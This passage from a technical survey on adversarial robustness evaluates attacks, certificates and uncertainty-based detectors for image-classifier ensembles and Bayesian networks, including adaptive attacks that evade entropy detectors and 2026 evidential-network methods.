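- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also towards nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It doesn't use gradients.

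An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Their settings are fixed, so a researcher can't accidentally weaken the test by choosing them badly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower.

Running AutoAttack on a large ensemble takes a lot of compute. The two APGD attacks use up to 1,000 gradient steps per image, so an ensemble of 1,000 networks needs up to a million gradient computations for each image before FAB and Square Attack begin. HyperGAN's MNIST networks are small enough that running AutoAttack on a sample of images would still be practical.

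AutoAttack can also fail. It was proposed as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists both a defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That paper partly automates the design of the test with an algorithm that assembles a new combination of attacks from components such as those in AutoAttack.

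### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the answer for an image, so certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One approach replaces each pixel with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and bounds the value of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible logit for the true class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, the image is certified. The calculation is fast, but the ranges are often much too wide because it ignores how the units' values depend on one another.

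For an ensemble that averages logits, one can calculate each member's lowest possible margin and average the results. If the average is positive for every wrong class, no allowed perturbation fools the ensemble. The computation grows in proportion to the number of members, but the method doesn't account for one member's margin rising as another's falls. For example, if one pixel can change by up to 0.2 in either direction, and a change of t gives two networks margins of 1 − 10t and 1 + 10t, each margin can fall to −1. The method therefore can't certify the ensemble, although the averaged margin is always 1.

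Analysing the members together would preserve this cancellation, but the computation required can grow much faster. Each ReLU unit that could be on or off within the ball can double the number of cases to check. With five such units per network, a single network has up to 32 cases and an ensemble of 100 has up to 2⁵⁰⁰. Solvers can rule out many cases at once, but they may still not finish.

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the networks' internal structure. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and takes the ensemble's most common answer. If the ensemble assigns a noisy copy to the true class with probability p above one half, no perturbation with L2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change that answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. On MNIST, a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε has L2 length 28ε. The table shows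 the share of noisy copies that the ensemble must classify correctly when σ = 0.25.

| Dataset | ε | L2 length to cover | Share of noisy copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.28 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | more than 99.9999999% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4 | indistinguishable from 100% |

Smoothing is therefore a realistic way to test for robustness at ε = 0.01 on MNIST, but not at the usual radii. Croce and Hein likewise wrote in 2020 that provable defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large radii, and Feng and colleagues noted in 2024 that guarantees apply only to perturbations much smaller than the usual ones.

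With 10,000 noisy copies of each image, an ensemble of 100 networks needs a million forward passes per image. Pairing each copy with one randomly generated network would reduce this to 10,000, but the guarantee would then cover a vote among single networks instead of the averaged prediction. In either case, the guarantee holds only with high probability, because p is an estimate from a finite sample. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original ensemble, run without noise, could still have an adversarial example within the same radius.

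## Does entropy still detect an attacker who targets the entropy too?

Entropy usually does not detect an attacker who targets it too. When researchers attacked an uncertainty score together with the classifier's answer, most detectors either missed nearly every attack or did worse than random rejection. The clearest exception is a small Bayesian network on MNIST. Even when a detector can be evaded, the attacker may need a larger perturbation or succeed on fewer images.

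### What the detector costs the attacker

Gradient attacks work on any quantity that changes smoothly with the pixels, and predictive entropy is one. Its gradient is

∇ₓH[p̄] = −Σ log p̄(y) ∇ₓp̄(y)

where the sum runs over classes. A white-box attacker already needs the gradients of the averaged probabilities to run FGSM or PGD on the ensemble, so the entropy's gradient takes him little extra work. Keeping the threshold τ secret doesn't prevent this, because he can simply push the entropy as low as possible.

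Adding a detector never makes the attack easier, because every input that fools the ensemble and keeps its entropy below τ would also fool the ensemble without the detector. The detector does flag some of the inputs that fool the ensemble, so the smallest successful perturbation stays the same or grows, and the success rate at a fixed ε stays the same or falls. The size of these changes measures how much protection the detector adds.

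The linear estimate from the analysis of small gradient steps gives a rough idea of how large a perturbation this attacker needs. For example, a two-class ensemble that averages its members' logits might have a margin of 8 on a clean image and a margin gradient whose L1 norm is 2,000. With τ = 0.3 nats, the detector raises an alarm whenever the margin is between −2.33 and 2.33.

| Attacker's aim | Margin to reach | ε needed |
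|---|---|---|
| A false alarm on a correct answer | 2.33 | 0.0028 |
| A wrong answer | 0 | 0.0040 |
| A wrong answer without an alarm | −2.33 | 0.0052 |

Evading the detector takes a perturbation 29% larger than fooling the classifier alone. For an image with a clean margin of g, the ratio of the two perturbation sizes is (g + 2.33)/g. The detector accepts the clean image only if g is at least 2.33, so the ratio is at most 2. A lower threshold would force the attacker further past the boundary but cause more false alarms. Real ensembles can require a larger perturbation, because their members respond differently to it and the attacker must make them agree.

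### Dropout uncertainty against an adaptive attack

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors and evaded them all. The detector that was hardest to evade leaves dropout on at test time, runs the network 30 times and measures the variance of its outputs. That variance measures how much the runs disagree. It is closely related to mutual information but is not predictive entropy.

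The detector looked strong against attackers who ignored it. On MNIST, it caught 96% of adversarial examples made by FGSM and another early attack, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean images. Carlini and Wagner then used a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation in L2 norm that produces a chosen wrong class. The detector still caught 75% of these examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

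Their first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class that the input had to avoid, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting examples. The attack's objective combined the variance, which depends on probabilities, with a term based on logits. Probabilities can change by several orders of magnitude during a search, while logits change much less, so no fixed weighting of the two terms worked throughout.

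The successful attack looked for an image that many sampled dropout networks would all assign to the same wrong class. Its objective left out the variance, which is low when the networks agree. The attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector 98% of the time. If the researchers had stopped after their first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness.

The attack did need larger perturbations to evade the dropout detector. Their average L2 length rose from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.68 on MNIST, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10. Only one other detector required perturbations about as large on MNIST, and it did not work on CIFAR-10. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a length of 3.68 spread evenly over an MNIST image changes each pixel by 0.13. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 0.02, or five brightness levels out of 255. Carlini and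 Wagner judged that the MNIST changes were close to visible and that the CIFAR-10 changes were not. They considered dropout the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

These lengths are averages over successful attacks, with no fixed limit on the perturbation. The experiment therefore shows that the detector made successful perturbations larger on average, but not how often an attacker could succeed within a small L∞ ball such as ε = 0.01.

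### Average selective accuracy

Feng and colleagues tested predictive entropy itself on BNNs. They measured average selective accuracy, which the earlier comparison of FGSM and PGD also used. This is the accuracy on the images that the detector does not reject, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

Suppose half the images are attacked, and the classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 50% however many images are rejected. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% once half the images have been rejected. The worst possible detector rejects all the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero at the same point.

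Feng and colleagues give the perfect detector a score of 87.5% and the worst one 12.5%. These values assume that accuracy changes linearly as the rejection rate goes from 0% to 50%, but it follows a curve because the number of remaining images also shrinks. After a perfect detector has rejected a quarter of the images, two thirds of the rest are clean, so accuracy is 67%, not 75%. The exact limits are about 84.7% and 15.3%. This correction does not change the measured scores below, but it shows that some of them are as low as possible.

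### Attacking the answer and then the entropy

The adaptive attack by Feng and colleagues first runs PGD against the averaged prediction, then continues from the result to lower the entropy, staying within the original ε-ball. It doesn't need the true label. They found it more effective than using all the steps to change the prediction, or than optimizing a weighted sum of the two objectives.

These are the average selective accuracies at the usual radii:

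| Dataset and method | PGD on the answer only | Attack on answer and entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, variational (weights) | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, variational (functions) | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| FashionMNIST, variational (weights) | 30.7% | 24.9% |
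| FashionMNIST, variational (functions) | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, variational (weights) | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, variational (functions) | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Targeting the entropy made the most difference for variational inference on MNIST, where PGD that targeted only the answer had left the detector's score some way above its minimum. On CIFAR-10 it added little, because ordinary PGD had already made most of the mistakes confident. The score for dropout on MNIST rose by nearly 3 points, but this may be chance, since the two scores have standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.8 points.

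Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST is the only case where the detector stayed above chance; on FashionMNIST, the same method fell below it. The MNIST score of 60.2% is about 10 points better than random rejection, but a perfect detector would be nearly 35 points better. Entropy therefore still carried some information about which images the attacker had changed, even when the attack targeted entropy too, though a stronger attack might lower the score.

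Feng and colleagues credit Grosse and co-authors with an earlier attack of this kind, published in 2018, which targeted both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier. The result shows the vulnerability in a Bayesian model that isn't a neural network.

### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

The same researchers attacked the detection of OOD images. The attacker only has to lower the entropy, because any answer to an image from an unknown class is already wrong. They mixed equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images and perturbed only the OOD ones, which were FashionMNIST clothing for the MNIST networks, MNIST digits for the FashionMNIST networks, and SVHN house numbers for the CIFAR-10 networks.

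| Dataset and method | No attack | FGSM on the entropy | PGD on the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 83.9% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.9% | 55.2% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, variational (weights) | 83.9% | 48.2% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, variational (functions) | 84.1% | 60.0% | 15.5% |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 77.6% | 61.9% | 45.1% |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 77.1% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
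| FashionMNIST, variational (weights) | 75.3% | 46.5% | 16.8% |
| FashionMNIST, variational (functions) | 76.8% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.5% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, variational (weights) | 79.2% | 73.0% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, variational (functions) | 80.5% | 78.2% | 15.2% |

Without an attack, the MNIST detectors scored close to the maximum of 84.7%. A PGD perturbation of 8/255 was enough to lower the CIFAR-10 detectors' scores almost exactly to the minimum, which means they rejected nearly every familiar photograph before they rejected any house numbers. FGSM at the same radius lowered their scores by only 2 to 6 points, so testing with FGSM alone would have made them look robust.

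Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again held up best, although its scores of 47.2% and 45.1% are slightly worse than random rejection. Ordinary OOD benchmarks do not measure robustness to these PGD attacks. A detector can separate two collections of images almost perfectly even if an attacker may find low-entropy inputs within a small distance of nearly every unfamiliar image.

### Corrupting the score without changing the answer

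An attacker can also make an uncertainty score useless without changing any predictions. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) lowers a model's confidence in its correct predictions and raises it in its incorrect ones. It shrinks any perturbation that would change the predicted class, so someone who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

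They give the example of a company that lends only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants the company to lose money can take bad applicants the model already misjudges and move them to the top of the list by altering their inputs. These altered inputs are not adversarial examples as defined here, because the model made the same mistakes before the attack.

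Galil and El-Yaniv attacked several kinds of confidence score for ImageNet classifiers, including the average top-class probability of a deep ensemble and the predictive entropy of a network with dropout. Under their strongest attack on EfficientNet, roughly 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong. The perturbations can be smaller than those of an ordinary attack because the image never has to cross a class boundary. In the linear example, a false alarm requires ε = 0.0028 and a wrong answer requires 0.004. The attack also does some damage each time it makes a wrong prediction rank above a right one in confidence, so it doesn't simply succeed or fail on each image.

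The method is hard to use on a large scale because the attacker must know each image's true label to decide whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. He does not need the model's weights, because he can compute gradients on an ensemble of other networks instead.

This means an attacker can deliberately trigger false alarms in an entropy detector. If the system passes flagged inputs to a person, the attacker could fill that person's queue with ordinary images that the ensemble classifies correctly. Raising the threshold to reduce these alarms would let more real attacks through.

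An attacker can also use uncertainty to choose which parts of an image to change. In *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021) used mutual information to find the regions where a classifier was uncertain, then perturbed only those regions. Against a BNN on CIFAR-10, an ordinary attack changed 99% of the pixel values and reduced accuracy to 0%, while the restricted attack changed 63% and reduced accuracy to 0.13%. They did not try to evade a detector.

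### Drawing fresh networks

A defender with a BNN or a weight generator such as HyperGAN can draw new networks for every input, so the attacker cannot know which networks will classify his image. This hinders an attacker who has fitted the perturbation to one small ensemble, as in the HyperGAN experiment. But he can instead fit it to the distribution the networks are drawn from, which doesn't change between draws.

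Write P(y) for the average prediction over the whole distribution. A fresh ensemble's averaged prediction p̄ varies from draw to draw, but its mean is P. Entropy is a concave function, which means that averaging several predictions never gives an entropy below the average of their separate entropies. It follows that

E[H(p̄)] ≤ H(P)

where E is the average over fresh draws. Redrawing therefore cannot, on average, raise the entropy above that of the whole distribution. Suppose an attacker finds an image for which H(P) is 0.05 nats. The chance that a fresh ensemble has an entropy above τ = 0.3 is then at most 0.05/0.3, or 17%, regardless of the ensemble's size. If he gets H(P) down to 0.01, the chance is at most 3%.

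A similar calculation applies to the answer. If the margin varies across single networks like a Gaussian, and the attack has pushed its mean half a standard deviation below zero, a single fresh network would still be right 31% of the time. An average of 10 would be right 6% of the time, and an average of 100 almost never. Large ensembles vary less from draw to draw, which is usually an advantage but here makes redrawing less useful.

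Redrawing can still make the attack harder because the attacker sees only a sample of the distribution and needs a perturbation that works on networks outside that sample. The dropout experiment measures this added difficulty, since the successful attack had to work whichever units dropout switched off. Carlini and Wagner attribute most of the fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 to this requirement. Examples that transfer between networks needed perturbations about four times as large as examples made for one known network.

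A perturbation that works across random draws needs to be only slightly larger to work reliably on a separately trained network. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout networks on different subsets of the data. Attacks on one fooled the other 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the average perturbation was 15% larger.

The attacker doesn't need a large sample of networks. Feng and colleagues used 10 at each step of their attacks and found no need for more, although the BNN averaged 100 to make its prediction. For HyperGAN, an attacker who has the generator can produce networks as easily as the defender can. Ratzlaff and Li did not test such an attacker.

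Randomness also gives the attacker more tries if he can submit the same image repeatedly. If each random draw of networks gives him a 20% chance of a wrong answer without an alarm, ten attempts give him an 89% chance of at least one. A defender can prevent this by always using the same networks for the same image, but the attacker may be able to get a new draw by changing one pixel slightly.

### Why detection is about as hard as classification

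Florian Tramèr showed in 2022 that a reliable detector of adversarial examples at one perturbation radius can be turned into a reliable classifier at half that radius. Detecting adversarial examples is therefore closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it seems, even though a detector only has to recognise that something is wrong.

Suppose a classifier and its detector work perfectly for a certain clean image at radius ε. The classifier gives the right answer on the clean image without an alarm, and every input within ε of it either gets the right answer or sets off the alarm. An attacker now moves the image by at most ε/2. The defender can recover the correct class as follows:

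1. Search all inputs within ε/2 of the attacked image for one that does not set off the alarm.
2. Return the class that the classifier gives to that input.

The search always succeeds, because the original image lies within ε/2 of the attacked one. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector works at that distance, so any input it doesn't flag must be classified correctly.

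The search is difficult because, at a radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ possible inputs. A gradient search would be much faster than checking them all, but it might miss the accepted inputs, and the argument requires a search that never misses them. The construction therefore proves what a detector would imply, but it is not a practical way to build a classifier.

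The reduction is still useful for judging claims. It would turn a detector that works in this strict sense on 95% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.02 into a classifier with 95% robust accuracy at ε = 0.01. The five adversarially trained networks of Yang and colleagues had 69.6% robust accuracy at that ε. The reduction doesn't rule out such a detector, because the resulting classifier would be far too slow to use. But Feng and colleagues conclude that claims about detectors deserve the same scrutiny as claims about robust classifiers. The reduction doesn't apply to an AUROC measured on a fixed set of attacks, which is a much weaker claim.

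### Detectors published in 2026

Several recent detectors use a score related to predictive entropy but need only one network. An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a single set of probabilities. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible class probabilities. The prediction is the mean of this distribution, which is α divided by the sum of the parameters. For two classes, α = (2, 2) and α = (200, 200) both predict 50% for each class, so the entropy of the mean is 0.693 nats in both cases, even though the second reflects far more evidence.

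*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) combines this kind of network with adversarial training in a method called EV-AT. During training, an attacker looks for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters, and the network learns to keep them stable. This attacker therefore targets the quantities from which the network computes its entropy.

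The attackers in the published tests do not target the entropy. Sournac and colleagues used AutoAttack and PGD with 20 or 100 steps, which are standard attacks that try to change the model's answer. The table shows how well the uncertainty score separated wrong answers from right ones on CIFAR-10, with both attacks at a radius of 8/255.

| Images | Accuracy | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.2% | 0.857 |
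| AutoAttack | 55.4% | 0.970 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 58.7% | 0.791 |

AutoAttack caused more errors than PGD, but the errors were much easier to detect. Networks with ordinary adversarial training show the same gap, with scores of 0.975 under AutoAttack and 0.777 under PGD, so EV-AT is not the cause. The gap is probably because AutoAttack's standard code returns the original image when every attack fails, so the correct predictions are made on clean images and stay confident. PGD perturbs every image, which makes many correct predictions less certain. AutoAttack can therefore make an uncertainty score look better than it is, even though it is a demanding test of accuracy.

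When every method used predictive entropy as its score, EV-AT did slightly better under attack than other kinds of adversarial training. For each threshold, the researchers calculated the share of all inputs that the model both accepted and got wrong, then averaged over thresholds. Under 100-step PGD, with one of their data augmentation methods, this average was 13.1% for EV-AT and 13.4% for the best alternative. On clean images, another alternative matched EV-AT at 2.85%. The improvement under attack may not come from targeting the evidence during training. In a comparison using AutoAttack, a version whose training attacker targeted only the answer averaged 6.4% accepted errors, while the full method averaged 6.7%.

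Adversarial training could still help against an attacker who targets the entropy, because it limits how far a perturbation can move the prediction. Sournac and colleagues include a bound on how much the entropy can then change. If an attack can shift at most a tenth of the probability from some classes to others, the entropy of a ten-class prediction can change by at most 0.54 nats. But training doesn't guarantee such a limit, and attacks at 8/255 still changed the answer on about a third of the images. Testing with an attack that directly lowers the entropy of wrong answers would show whether entropy still detects them.

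Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, add a disagreement test to an already trained evidential network. Their method makes several copies of each input, altered in ways that should not change the label. If the network's internal representations of the copies conflict, the method raises the uncertainty estimate. The copies act as ensemble members, although one network processes them all. Barker and colleagues report that the method reduced the share of adversarial inputs the system accepted by up to about 90%, and the share of OOD inputs by up to about 55%.

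The protection this gives depends on the attacker's goal. A perturbation aimed only at the original image may well fail on altered copies, just as one aimed at a single network may fail on others. But an attacker who knows the method can look for a perturbation on which the copies agree, and an attack based on agreement defeated dropout uncertainty. A large reduction under attacks on the answer therefore doesn't establish a similar reduction under attacks on the conflict score.

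Of the 2026 detectors covered here, AMDS, Olukola and Rahimi's network-intrusion detector, has the most relevant test. It resisted two attacks designed with full knowledge of the system, but dropout uncertainty also survived its first adaptive attack, so AMDS may not hold against later ones. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) reports the validation scores of its two networks and the damage that FGSM does to image segmentation, but does not test an attacker who knows the detector.
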